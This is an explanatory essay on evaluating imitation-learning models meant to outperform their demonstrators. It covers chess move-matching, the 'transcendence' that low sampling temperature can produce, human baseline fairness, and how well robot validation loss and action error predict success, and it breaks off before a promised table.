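# Evaluating imitation-trained models meant to surpass their demonstrators

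## Imitation learning and what accuracy against demonstrations measures

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model, the imitator, learns a task by copying recorded examples of a demonstrator doing it. The demonstrator is usually a person, but it can be a group or another program. Engineers use imitation learning when a behaviour is easier to show than to specify. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

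Behaviour cloning is the simplest and most widely used form of imitation learning. It trains a model to predict what the demonstrator would do. Each training record pairs a situation with the action the demonstrator took in it. The model receives the situation and assigns a probability to each possible action, and training raises the probability of the demonstrator's action. The usual penalty is the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. Developers calculate the validation loss by applying the same penalty to demonstrations they kept out of training.

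### A running case: predicting chess moves

McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, trained an imitator called Maia on games from Lichess, a free chess site. Maia predicts the move a human will play, whereas most chess programs are built to find the best move. To test it, the researchers drew 10,000 games for each of nine bands of player rating. They discarded the first ten half-moves of every game, since players know many openings by heart, and every move made with under 30 seconds on the clock. For each of the roughly 500,000 positions left in each band, they checked whether Maia predicted the move the player had made. The share of correct predictions is the demonstration accuracy, which chess researchers call move-matching accuracy.

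*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a successor, Maia-3, matched the human move in 57.1% of 884,049 held-out positions, against 55.9% for the best earlier model. No model could reach 100%, because people faced with the same position play different moves. Accuracy also depends on whose moves the model has to predict. In a separate check for *Matilda* (2026), another chess project, the largest Maia-3 matched 52% of moves by players rated 900 to 1200 and 61% by players rated 2500 to 2800. *UniMaia* (2026) measures how often the model's top move is the human's move, and separately records how much probability the model gave to the human's move, which gives partial credit for near misses.

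The same procedure works for a robot arm, with a camera image in place of the chess position and a set of motor commands in place of the move. Motor commands are continuous numbers that almost never match exactly, so the evaluator instead measures the action error, which is the distance between the imitator's commands and the demonstrator's.

Language model developers do the same thing and call it supervised fine-tuning. They collect good written answers to a set of prompts and train the model to make those answers more probable. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that this is exactly imitation learning, with the prompt as the situation and the whole answer as a single action.

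### Accuracy and value

Joshi and colleagues start from the observation that a question can have a great many correct answers. A mathematics problem may have millions of valid solutions that differ in approach or just in wording, and any one of them earns full marks. Write *x* for the question, *y* for the model's answer and *d* for the demonstrator's answer, and let *r*(*x*, *y*) be a reward between 0 and 1 that says how good an answer really is. Two different quantities then describe the model:

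demonstration accuracy = the probability that *y* = *d*

value = the expected reward *r*(*x*, *y*), averaged over questions and over the model's answers

The demonstrator's answer appears only in the definition of accuracy, and the reward only in the definition of value. (When answers are simply right or wrong, Joshi and colleagues use the word "accuracy" for the value, which is the everyday sense of the word and a good way to get confused.)

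Suppose a club player finds the right move in 60 of 100 test positions, each with only one right move. A model that finds all 100 right moves has a value of 1, but its demonstration accuracy is 60% because it matches the player only where the player was right. A second model that copies the player's 60 right moves and replaces the 40 wrong ones with different wrong moves also has an accuracy of 60%, but its value is 0.6. A perfect copy of the player has an accuracy of 100% and a value of 0.6. In real chess, the engines that beat every human match human moves less often than Maia, a model trained to predict human moves.

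Suppose a question has 50 correct answers and the demonstrator picks one at random. A model that imitates the demonstrator perfectly will always be correct, but it will match the reference answer only 2% of the time. Similarly, Monroe and colleagues say that the best attainable accuracy for a version of their chess model trained on a strong engine's play is well under 100%, partly because some positions have several best moves.

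In a single-step task, accuracy against demonstrations limits how far a model's value can be from the demonstrator's. The two earn the same reward where their answers agree, and their rewards differ by at most 1 where they disagree. A model that disagrees with the demonstrator 5% of the time therefore has a value within 0.05 of the demonstrator's. This is reassuring if the goal is to equal the demonstrator, but it also means the model can't surpass the demonstrator by more than 0.05.

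Low validation loss doesn't guarantee a good model, even when every demonstration is correct. Joshi and colleagues prove that the model that gives the demonstrations the highest likelihood can have a value close to zero, however many demonstrations there are. For example, a question might have 101 correct answers, and the demonstrator might always give the same one. A wrong hypothesis replaces these with a list of 100 answers, of which only the demonstrator's is correct. A model that chooses evenly among the 101 correct answers is always right and gives the demonstrator's answer a probability of 1/101. A model that chooses evenly among the 100 answers on the wrong list gives it a probability of 1/100, so this model has the higher likelihood, but it is right only 1% of the time. More demonstrations don't help, and neither does holding some out, because they all contain the same answer. The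 example is contrived, but it shows that the problem can come from the score rather than the data. Likelihood does work well when the candidate models include one that behaves as the demonstrator does.

### Why accuracy became the default

Behaviour cloning needs only demonstrations and no contact with the environment (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, 2025). The same is true of scoring the result, because the evaluator only compares the model's predicted actions with the recorded ones and does not have to set up a robot, play a game or hire a judge. Monroe and colleagues had to run tournaments with 200 games between each pair of programs to measure how strongly a chess model plays. But they could test how well Maia-3 predicts people's moves on a test set that another group had already assembled, and compare it immediately with all its predecessors.

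Accuracy against demonstrations is often also the only measure available. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the true cost of an action may be unknown or unobserved, so people train on a stand-in, such as the rate of disagreement with the demonstrator. People tend to choose imitation because they can't write down the reward, so they also lack one for evaluation.

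Maia is meant to predict people's moves, so the move a person played is the correct answer. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025), which adapts such models to individual players, labels the player's move "ground-truth" in its training objective and also describes the judgement being copied as flawed. Both descriptions are correct. If the aim changes to good play but accuracy against human moves is still the score, that score depends on two assumptions that weren't needed for prediction.

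One assumption behind measuring accuracy against demonstrations is that the demonstrator is right. The field mostly takes this for granted. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2024) describes a teacher "assumed to be proficient", though its formal definition doesn't require proficiency. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) says that imitators are not generally designed to outperform their experts, though it lists methods that try to. Imitators can surpass their demonstrators, and when that is the goal, some mismatches with the demonstrations are improvements the evaluator hoped to see.

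The other assumption is that agreement on single steps carries over to whole tasks.

### Compounding errors

Held-out demonstrations test an imitator only in situations that the demonstrator reached. In a rollout, one complete run of the model on a task, the imitator's own actions determine what it faces next. If a robot arm grips a peg slightly off-centre, for example, the next camera image may be unlike any in the demonstrations. The imitator then has little basis for choosing its next action, so it makes a larger error and moves further from the situations in the demonstrations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces the literature on these compounding errors back to the first work on imitation learning in 1988.

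Ross and colleagues give the classic bound. If the imitator disagrees with the demonstrator with probability ε in the demonstrator's own situations, the task lasts *T* steps, and the loss at each step is at most 1, then the imitator's total loss can exceed the demonstrator's by as much as *T*²ε. This is because the chance of making a mistake within *T* steps is at most about *T*ε, and a mistake can spoil all the remaining steps, at most *T* of them. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the bound is 100, the same as the loss from failing at every step. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the expected loss would be 1.

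That is a worst case, but Ross and colleagues cite a bad case from Kääriäinen, a sequence in which each output depends on the one before. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, their formula gives about 29 expected mistakes. If an evaluator fed the model the correct previous output at each step, the expected number would be one.

Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, in which developers run the imitator, ask the demonstrator what the right action would have been in the situations the imitator reached, add those answers to the training data and train again. If a competent demonstrator could recover from any slip with at most *u* of added loss, the imitator's extra loss over *T* steps shrinks to about *uT*ε. Here ε is now the error rate in the situations the imitator itself reaches, which ordinary held-out demonstrations don't measure.

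How much this matters depends on the kind of action. For discrete actions, such as chess moves or words, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that when a model is trained with the log loss, the number of demonstrations needed to come close to the demonstrator need not grow with the length of the task. This holds if the total reward stays within a fixed range and the class of models is not too complex and includes one that behaves as the demonstrator does. The paper's experiments on a walking simulation and an Atari game agreed with the theory, and those on text generation mostly did. The guarantee is about closeness to the demonstrator, and the paper explicitly does not assume that the demonstrator performs well.

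Theoretical results are much worse for continuous actions. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that in some control problems, any smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors in execution that are exponentially larger, in the length of the task, than its errors on the demonstrations. This holds even when the system is stable, meaning that disturbances die out by themselves. In the paper's simulation of such a problem, a controller that did nothing ended up closer to the right path than every trained imitator, though it would have had a large action error on the demonstrations. More elaborate imitators, including ones that commit to several actions at a time, made smaller errors in execution.

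Rollouts can also go badly for reasons other than compounding errors. Robot imitators commonly carry out several actions before taking in a new image, and the standard explanation for why this helps is that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to build up. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by training the same kind of imitator on two sorts of automated demonstrator, one that acted only on the current scene and one that also used what had happened earlier. When the demonstrator had no memory, the imitator did best taking in a new image after nearly every action. On a furniture-assembly task, using a variant of DAgger changed these results far less than changing the demonstrator did. The paper concludes that compounding errors matter, but that in its experiments it mattered more that the demonstrator acted on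 information the imitator never received. Human demonstrators always do this to some degree. In chess, for example, Maia-3 predicts moves substantially better when it also receives the previous seven positions, presumably because people follow plans.

### When anyone can learn the truth

To measure value, an evaluator needs some access to the reward. That access depends on what the evaluator can learn about a decision and when. Four situations are common.

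For some tasks, anyone can check immediately whether an answer is correct. A chess puzzle has a known solution, and a program either passes its tests or fails them. Evaluators can score these answers directly, so they have little reason besides habit to measure accuracy against demonstrations.

Some model outputs can be checked only after the fact. A forecast can be scored on its resolution date, and a robot's assembly attempt can be scored when it ends, by whether the part is in place. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) deals with questions whose correct answers exist but are unknown, such as forecasts of future events and evaluations of chess positions. The forecasts will eventually resolve cleanly, but the result of a chess game also depends on all the later moves, so it is only weak evidence about any single move.

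A decision can also prevent evaluators from learning whether it was correct. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail before trial never finds out whether that person would have come back to court. If an imitator trained on judges' rulings recommends release in that case, its answer counts as a mismatch, but there is no outcome to show who was right, and waiting won't produce one. An evaluator can't go back and release the defendant the way they could return to a chess position and try the other move.

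Sometimes people dispute what the truth is. Two careful readers of the same article may disagree about which of two summaries is better, and no later event will settle the question. The definition of value still applies, but it needs a reward function, and in these cases somebody has to decide whose judgement supplies that function before value can be measured.

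## Deciding what counts as better than the demonstrator

An imitator surpasses its demonstrator when its value is higher than the demonstrator's. If one person supplied every demonstration, the imitator has only one value to exceed. But most training sets come from many people, so "better than people" can mean several different things.

### Four standards

Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, sets out four standards for calling a model superhuman. Each compares the model's average error with an error calculated from people's answers. He defines them for numerical answers, using squared error, but they also work for right-or-wrong answers if a majority vote replaces the average of people's answers.

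Suppose three demonstrators are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. All three are right on 34.3% of questions (0.7³) and exactly two are right on 44.1% (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so their majority answer is right 78.4% of the time. All three are wrong on 2.7% (0.3³), so at least one is right 97.3% of the time.

| Standard | What the model has to beat | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
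| Weak | The average person | 70% |
| Medium | The group's combined answer | 78.4% |
| Strong | The best single person over all questions | 70% |
| Super-strong | The best person on each question | 97.3% |

A model that is right 75% of the time beats each of the three individuals, but it loses to their majority vote and falls far short of the super-strong standard. Its developer could truthfully say that it is better than every demonstrator, while a critic could truthfully reply that taking the majority vote of all three would work better.

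Either the medium or the strong standard can be the higher one. The vote beats the best individual in this example, but if one demonstrator were right 90% of the time and the other two 50%, the vote would be right only 70% of the time. The gaps between the standards also depend on whether people make the same mistakes. If the three demonstrators always got the same questions wrong, all four standards would be 70% and the 75% model would beat them all. An evaluator needs several people's answers to the same questions, because their separate scores don't show how their errors overlap.

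The super-strong standard rises with the number of people, even if they know nothing. If 20 people guess at random on questions with four options, at least one of them is right 99.7% of the time. Nobody could use such a panel, because they wouldn't know whom to believe. The standard also isn't always the hardest one when answers are numbers. If two people guess 90 and 110 and the truth is 100, their average is closer than either guess.

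The right standard depends on what the model would replace. If a court assigns each bail case to whichever judge is on duty, the average judge is the natural baseline. A clinic that has three radiologists vote on each scan should compare the model with that vote. A claim that the model contains knowledge nobody in the group has must meet the super-strong standard.

### How an imitator can surpass its source

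In *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis say that people are often confused about how an agent that only mimics an expert could outperform that expert. They describe the usual view that the quality of the demonstrations sets a ceiling and that even perfect imitation reproduces the expert's mistakes. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues show that, in a simple setting, this ceiling holds for a model that samples answers in proportion to their probabilities, but not for one that always gives its most probable answer.

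In their setting there are *k* experts, and a randomly chosen expert answers each question. A model that trains on unlimited data of this kind learns the average of the experts' probabilities:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = (1/*k*) × [*p*₁(*y* | *x*) + … + *p*ₖ(*y* | *x*)]

The model achieves "transcendence" if its value is higher than that of the best expert, which is Cunningham's strong standard.

A model that samples its answers from these learned probabilities behaves like someone who draws an expert's name from a hat for each question and gives that expert's answer. Its value is therefore the average of the experts' values, which can't exceed the value of the best expert.

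Developers can usually avoid sampling this way by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable answers. Usually, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while a temperature close to 0 makes the model nearly always give its most probable answer.

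Suppose two chess players face a position with one good move. Each finds it 40% of the time, but otherwise the first plays blunder A and the second plays blunder B. The model learns to give the good move a probability of 40% and each blunder 30%. At a temperature of 1, it plays the good move as often as the players do. This rises to 47% at a temperature of 0.5 and 90% at 0.1, and near 0 the model always plays the good move. A low temperature acts as a vote between the players, and the good move wins because they agree on it but make different blunders. Zhang and colleagues prove that a low enough temperature achieves transcendence exactly when always giving the most probable answer would beat the best expert.

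This also works with a single demonstrator whose mistakes are random. If a player knows the right move but sometimes plays a random one instead, the right move is still the most common in the data, and the model will play it every time. But if the player makes the same mistake every time, the right move doesn't appear in the data.

Lowering the sampling temperature can make a chess model play considerably better without changing its validation loss or its accuracy on held-out demonstrations. The loss depends on the probabilities the model has learned, and the accuracy depends on which move it ranks first, neither of which changes with temperature. An evaluator should therefore test the model at the temperature its users will get.

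### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on games from Lichess. They trained three models only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The models learned to continue the written record of a game and received neither the rules nor the players' ratings.

The researchers measured the models' strength by having them play Stockfish, a chess engine with adjustable levels. They first rated three of its levels at 1552, 1842 and 2142 by having them play several hundred games against versions of Maia on Lichess. Each model then played 100 games against each level. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

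At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They surpassed their caps only at low temperatures. The Stockfish ratings are uncertain by about 45 to 60 points, much less than the gain of almost 500 points for the model capped at 1000. This is good evidence that an imitator can beat every player it learned from, at least in chess.

Most of the gain came from a few positions. In 100 games by the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature raised its chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits how weak players lose, which is by playing reasonably for a while and then blundering. An evaluator who samples a few dozen ordinary positions could therefore miss most of the difference.

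The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because a player rated 1500 is not a noisy player rated 2000, whereas a player rated 1000 is something like a noisy player rated 1500. To check this, they measured how varied people's moves were in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of games. The moves were most varied in the data capped at 1000 and least in the data capped at 1500, as the explanation predicts. But there were only three datasets, and the measure leaves out most of the middle game, where positions rarely repeat. I expect that diversity matters, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

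A vote removes only the mistakes that people make separately. Suppose 60% of the players in the training data fall for a particular trap. A model that samples faithfully falls for it 60% of the time, but at a low temperature it falls for it every time, so on that position it is worse than the average player it learned from. The test set therefore has to include cases where demonstrators make the same mistake. Finding these cases requires a source of truth other than the demonstrators, such as a strong engine in chess or resolved outcomes in forecasting. Keeping only the cases on which demonstrators agree doesn't help, because they also agree when they share an error.

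### Denoising, selection and generalisation

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can surpass its demonstrators. In skill denoising, the model cancels out people's random errors, as a vote would. In skill selection, it answers each question as the people who know the subject would. In skill generalisation, it combines what different people know to answer a question that none of them could.

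The researchers tested all three in an invented world of about 25,000 people, places and other entities, connected by 54,500 facts. Simulated experts, each with their own gaps in knowledge and false beliefs, wrote paragraphs about this world. Because the researchers built the world, they had a complete answer key, which evaluators of real imitators seldom have.

In the denoising experiment, each of 100 experts knew a random 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest. A model trained on their paragraphs got over 80% of the facts right at a temperature of 0, but stayed close to 20% at a temperature of 1. The true answer didn't need a majority, because on a typical fact about 20 experts gave it and the other 80 were split among many false answers.

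Selection works even when people share misconceptions, provided they write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of legal and cryptographic questions, each scores 60%. If both write equally often about each field, a faithful imitator also scores 60%. If the expert in each field instead writes 90% of that field's answers, the imitator scores 84% (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30%) without any change in sampling temperature.

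Abreu and colleagues prove a general condition for two experts, *a* and *b*. Write *r*ₐ(*x*) for the expected reward of expert *a* on question *x*, and *g*ₐ(*x*) for the probability that an answer to *x* in the data comes from *a*. A faithful imitator can beat both experts only if, averaged over the test questions,

(*r*ₐ(*x*) − *r*_b(*x*)) × (*g*ₐ(*x*) − *g*_b(*x*)) > 0

This means that the expert who is better on a question must also be more likely to answer it. When both experts are equally likely to answer every question, the left side is zero, which agrees with the impossibility result in *Transcendence*. In the invented world, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own subjects.

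This condition fails where the most talkative people know the least. Cunningham gives conspiracy theories and pseudoscience as likely cases. An evaluator should report results by subject, since a good overall score can hide subjects where the model has learned from poorly informed people. The mix of subjects also matters, because a test that covers many fields makes any one specialist look weak.

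Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, built selection into the training method by using the record of who gave each demonstration to estimate that person's skill in each situation. In one experiment, three simulated demonstrators each mastered one of three tasks in a small grid world, and the researchers varied how often they acted well in the other two. When they almost never did, the average demonstrator scored 0.40, the best 0.44 and the imitator 0.70. When they acted well 20% of the time, the best demonstrator scored 0.76 and the imitator 0.86. At 50%, the imitator still scored 0.86, but the best demonstrator scored 0.90. The same imitator score was better than the best demonstrator's in one case and worse in the other, so a claim to have surpassed the demonstrators means little without their scores.

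Generalisation is the hardest route. Abreu and colleagues asked questions that joined two facts no single expert knew together, such as which award the screenwriter of a certain film had received. Their model answered 34% correctly, against 20% for a shortcut based on which names and relations occur together. Varying the wording of the training paragraphs raised the model's accuracy to 37%. Letting it write down the intermediate fact first raised accuracy to over 60%, though they point out that this turns the problem back into selection, because some expert knows each of the two facts. To test generalisation, an evaluator needs questions that no demonstrator could answer, an answer key from another source, and a measure of how well simple shortcuts would score.

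Cunningham describes two more ways a model could surpass people. First, it might have better prior assumptions than people and so find a pattern they missed, though he knows of no clear example in a language model. The wording of a test could hide such a pattern, because the model may answer as a person would when asked where Venus will be on a certain date, but might use the pattern when prompted to complete an astronomer's record of that date. Second, a model can learn from people's tacit knowledge. People can often recognise a good text or picture that they couldn't produce, so a model that learns from their ratings can produce better ones than they can.

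### A fair comparison

Whichever standard the evaluator chooses, the human score depends on how the people were tested. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined the human baselines for SuperGLUE, a set of ten language-understanding tasks on which models had overtaken people. The human score was an average of individual scores on one task and came from a majority vote on most others, so the baselines mixed the weak and medium standards. On almost every task, people answered only part of the test that the models took, in one case 3% of it. Pay on one task averaged $3.60 an hour. Some of the official answers were also wrong or doubtful, which penalises people who read carefully. Tedeschi and colleagues conclude that the claims of superhuman performance had no sound basis, but that nobody could claim the opposite either.

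The time limit can determine whether a model or a person scores higher. In *PaperBench* (2025), people and AI agents tried to replicate AI research papers. An agent running OpenAI's o1 model led in the early hours, but its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour, and people overtook it after 24 hours. The winner would therefore have been different at six hours than at 36.

The tools people can use also affect the human baseline. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) used human scores from a set of research-engineering tasks on which people had access to AI tools, and it warns that this may have raised their scores. Comparisons with such a baseline are hard to interpret because the human side already includes some AI.

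It is difficult to give the model and the demonstrator equal information. Human demonstrators often know things that the imitator never receives, such as the plan a chess player is following. Models can also have an advantage if they have learned the habits of whoever wrote the test. Tedeschi and colleagues describe tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Some models did surprisingly well without seeing the first sentence, because single words in the second, often negations, indicated the answer. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), which deals with games, treats each kind of fairness as a matter of degree. It also observes that people praise a human player for calculating further ahead but may call the same advantage unfair in a machine.

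For a fair comparison, people and models also need the same goal. Cunningham discusses a model by Stiennon and colleagues whose summaries people preferred to human-written ones 70% of the time. The raters worked from explicit criteria, but he found no sign that the human writers had an incentive to meet them. The model may have won partly because only it was optimized to satisfy the raters. Instructions can also give people a different goal. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* told people on some tasks to reach a threshold score and on others to score as highly as they could in eight hours. Someone who stops at the threshold hasn't shown how well they could have done.

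*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It asks developers to describe the conditions of any human baseline, including the time people spent and the incentives they had, and to use the same metrics for people and models where possible. It warns that people without enough time, resources or motivation will produce an artificially low baseline.

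Recorded demonstrations can be a poor baseline for the same reason. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) discusses the distinction between performance, which is what someone did on a test, and competence, which is what they can do. Moves from online chess games show how people played with the clock running, and the same players might do much better with an hour to think. Their timed play is the right comparison if the evaluator only wants to know whether the model should replace people who work under time pressure. To support a claim that the model is more capable than they are, the evaluator has to compare them under equal conditions.

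### When human judgement defines the right answer

For some tasks, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a dog, people's judgement is only evidence of the truth. If a model is right where all the labellers were wrong, a test that uses their labels as the answer key will count its answer as an error. Cunningham suggests taking new photographs of known objects, or blurring old ones whose contents are clear, so that the evaluator knows the answer without relying on what people see in the test image.

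For other tasks, human judgement defines the right answer, or nearly does. Cunningham argues that a sentence has a certain meaning roughly because the average person takes it to have that meaning. A model then can't be more correct than people as a group, but it can be more correct than individuals. Suppose the right answer is whatever most of a large panel would say. If a typical member agrees with the majority 80% of the time and a model agrees 90% of the time, the model beats the typical member, and perhaps every member. A model could also outperform amateurs where experts define the right answer, as when a senior employee's considered view settles a content moderation question.

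In these cases, "better" therefore means better according to particular judges, and the evaluator has to name them. Tedeschi and colleagues describe two ways of collecting judgements on subjective questions, such as whether a post is hateful. In the first, raters apply a single written policy, which a model can then apply more reliably than they do. In the second, raters give their own views. If those views differ between groups, there may be no single right answer, and the evaluator should report the model's agreement with each group separately.

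## What accuracy against demonstrations still tells you

Suppose every question in a test has one right and one wrong option, and the evaluator scores models against the answers of a demonstrator who is right 80% of the time. A perfect copy of the demonstrator scores 100%, while a model that is always right scores 80%. A third model is right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the demonstrator's. It agrees with the demonstrator when both are right (0.9 × 0.8 = 72%) and when both are wrong (0.1 × 0.2 = 2%), for a total score of 74%. The copy therefore ranks first, although it is right only 80% of the time and is the least accurate of the three models.

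### Why shared mistakes distort the ranking

Write *p* for the share of questions the model gets right, *q* for the share the reference gets right, and *c* for the share on which both are wrong. At least one of them is right on 1 − *c* of the questions, so both are right on *p* + *q* − (1 − *c*). Adding the questions on which both are wrong gives

agreement = *p* + *q* − 1 + 2*c*

All models are scored against the same demonstrations, so their agreement differs only because of *p*, the share of answers a model gets right, and *c*, the share on which it repeats the demonstrator's mistakes. A one-point increase in *p* raises agreement by one point, but a one-point increase in *c* raises it by two.

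If the model's mistakes are independent of the demonstrator's, *c* equals (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). With *q* at 80%, agreement is then 0.2 + 0.6*p*, so better models always score higher, but a lead of 10 points in right answers becomes 6 points in agreement. If the demonstrator is right only 55% of the time, the same lead shrinks to one point, which takes a very large test to detect.

Without independence, the better model has higher agreement with the demonstrator only if its lead in *p* is more than twice the other model's lead in *c*. Imitation training makes this condition harder to meet, because it rewards matching the demonstrator even when the demonstrator is wrong. Suppose a model has learned everything the demonstrator knows and none of the demonstrator's mistakes, so that it is always right. If further training teaches it those mistakes one by one, its agreement rises from 80% to 100%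 while its share of right answers falls from 100% to 80%.

| Model | Right answers | Agreement with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy of the demonstrator | 80% | 100% |
| Copies all the right answers and half of the mistakes | 90% | 90% |
| Always right | 100% | 80% |
| Right 90% of the time, independent mistakes | 90% | 74% |
| Right 80% of the time, independent mistakes | 80% | 68% |
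| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% |

Two of these models are right 90% of the time, but their agreement with the demonstrator differs by 16 points because one of them makes mistakes only on cases the demonstrator also gets wrong.

With more than two options, a model and a demonstrator can both be wrong but give different answers, so the model's mistake raises its score only when it matches the demonstrator's. Independent mistakes seldom match when there are many options, but an imitator's mistakes often match the demonstrator's because it learned them from the demonstrator. The same thing happens when evaluators score a translation by its similarity to a human one. If the human translator chose a clumsy phrase, a model scores higher by choosing it too.

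### A better predictor and a weaker player

AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without any human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) compares it with a second network of the same design, trained to predict human experts' moves. The second network predicted professional players' moves more accurately, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of starting to train. An evaluator who chose between the two by their accuracy on human moves would have picked the weaker player.

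In the games, each player combined its network with a search that looks ahead from the current position. The search uses the network both to suggest moves and to estimate who is winning, so part of AlphaGo Zero's advantage may come from judging positions better rather than suggesting better moves. The search also adds a great deal of playing strength. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it.

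A second experiment in the paper distinguishes accuracy from strength more clearly, because two design changes raised strength by almost the same amount but moved accuracy in opposite directions. Silver and colleagues trained four networks of different designs on one fixed set of AlphaGo Zero's games. Switching to a newer type of network made predictions of professional moves more accurate and raised playing strength by over 600 rating points. Using one network instead of two to suggest moves and estimate the winner made the predictions slightly less accurate but raised strength by about another 600 points. On this scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

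### Validation loss and action error in robotics

Robot developers have a strong reason to want a useful score they can compute from recorded demonstrations, since every rollout on a real arm takes minutes and someone has to reset the scene by hand. Several studies from 2026 check two such scores, validation loss and action error, against how often the robot completed its task. The two scores behave quite differently.

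Validation loss and action error differ because many current robot imitators are diffusion or flow-matching models, which learn to remove random noise added to demonstrated actions. To act, the model starts from pure noise and removes it over several steps. The validation loss measures how well the model removes noise at every noise level, while the action error depends only on the finished action.

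In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained four families of imitator on 12 to 200 demonstrations of one task, in which an arm picks up a green ball from among red ones and drops it in a basket. In two of the families, Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, the validation loss rose two- to fivefold during training, while the action error stayed roughly level with few demonstrations and fell by up to 29% with many. Cowling attributes this to the models memorising the demonstrated actions and pulling any noisy input towards them, which makes them confidently wrong at many noise levels on a new demonstration even though the finished action keeps improving. Stopping training at the lowest validation loss would have ended every one of these runs a tenth of the way through.

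Stopping training when validation loss is lowest can leave a robot that can't do the task at all. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, taught a simulated arm to move a chess king between two named squares and tested each model 1,000 times. With 100 demonstrations, the validation loss was lowest after about 2,000 training updates, when the model never succeeded. By the end of training, the loss had more than doubled and the success rate had risen to 10%. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, also found, on two other simulated tasks, that the model with the lowest validation loss performed much worse than the final one.

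*Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real two-armed robots that threw bottles into a bin, loaded plates into a rack and turned mugs upright, with 50 trials per task. Validation loss was not significantly related to the robots' performance, but models with lower action error performed better. However, cutting the number of denoising steps lowers action error without improving the robot's performance, so evaluators have to hold that number fixed.

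This problem doesn't arise for an imitator that predicts its actions directly. Cowling also tested the ACT family, whose loss is itself a kind of action error, and the loss and the action error changed together during training.

### When action error ranks models correctly

Cowling is much less positive about action error than Allshire and colleagues. The study scored 82 trained models on 25 held-out demonstrations and compared the scores with 930 rollouts on the real arm. It used rank correlation, which is +1 when two measures put the models in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. Because lower error is better, a useful error measure should have a correlation with success close to −1.

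Within each model family, counting the training demonstrations would have predicted success just as well as measuring error did. The correlation between error and success ranged from −0.23 to −0.88 across families, but models trained on more demonstrations have both lower error and higher success. Cowling therefore calculated the correlation that would appear if success depended only on the number of demonstrations. For ACT it was −0.89, against an observed −0.88, and the other families gave similar results.

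Among models trained on the same demonstrations and differing only in random initialization, action error had no detectable relation to success. Most models had only ten rollouts, so their success rates were each uncertain by about 15 percentage points, and a weak relation could have gone undetected.

Across model families, those with lower error tended to succeed less often. At 200 demonstrations, the correlation between error and success was +0.90, and the family with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts. This result is weaker than it looks because it rests on only five families, and five families in random order would produce a reversal at least this strong about 4% of the time. The comparison was also uneven, because Cowling scored each family over the number of steps it executes before taking a new observation. That was 24 steps for Diffusion Policy and 100 for ACT, and predictions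 further ahead have larger errors.

Differences in what the studies varied explain much of the conflict between them. Allshire and colleagues compared models that learned from the same 7,000 hours of recordings and predicted 30 steps ahead. The models differed in architecture, batch size (the number of examples per training update) and length of training. Cowling varied the amount of data and compared families that predict different distances ahead.

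The same difference explains their opposite findings on training loss, the loss on the demonstrations a model learned from. Allshire and colleagues found that lower training loss went with better performance. In Cowling's experiments it went with worse performance, because a model trained on only 12 demonstrations can memorise them almost perfectly and still fail at the task. Training loss can help to compare models trained on the same dataset, but not to judge which dataset is better.

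In *Critical Interval MSE*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) varied one thing at a time. They compared 27 models on 49 simulated tasks and also reported selection regret, the drop in success rate from choosing the model with the lowest error instead of the most successful one. The table gives their results for plain action error and for a version that counts only the critical moments of a task.

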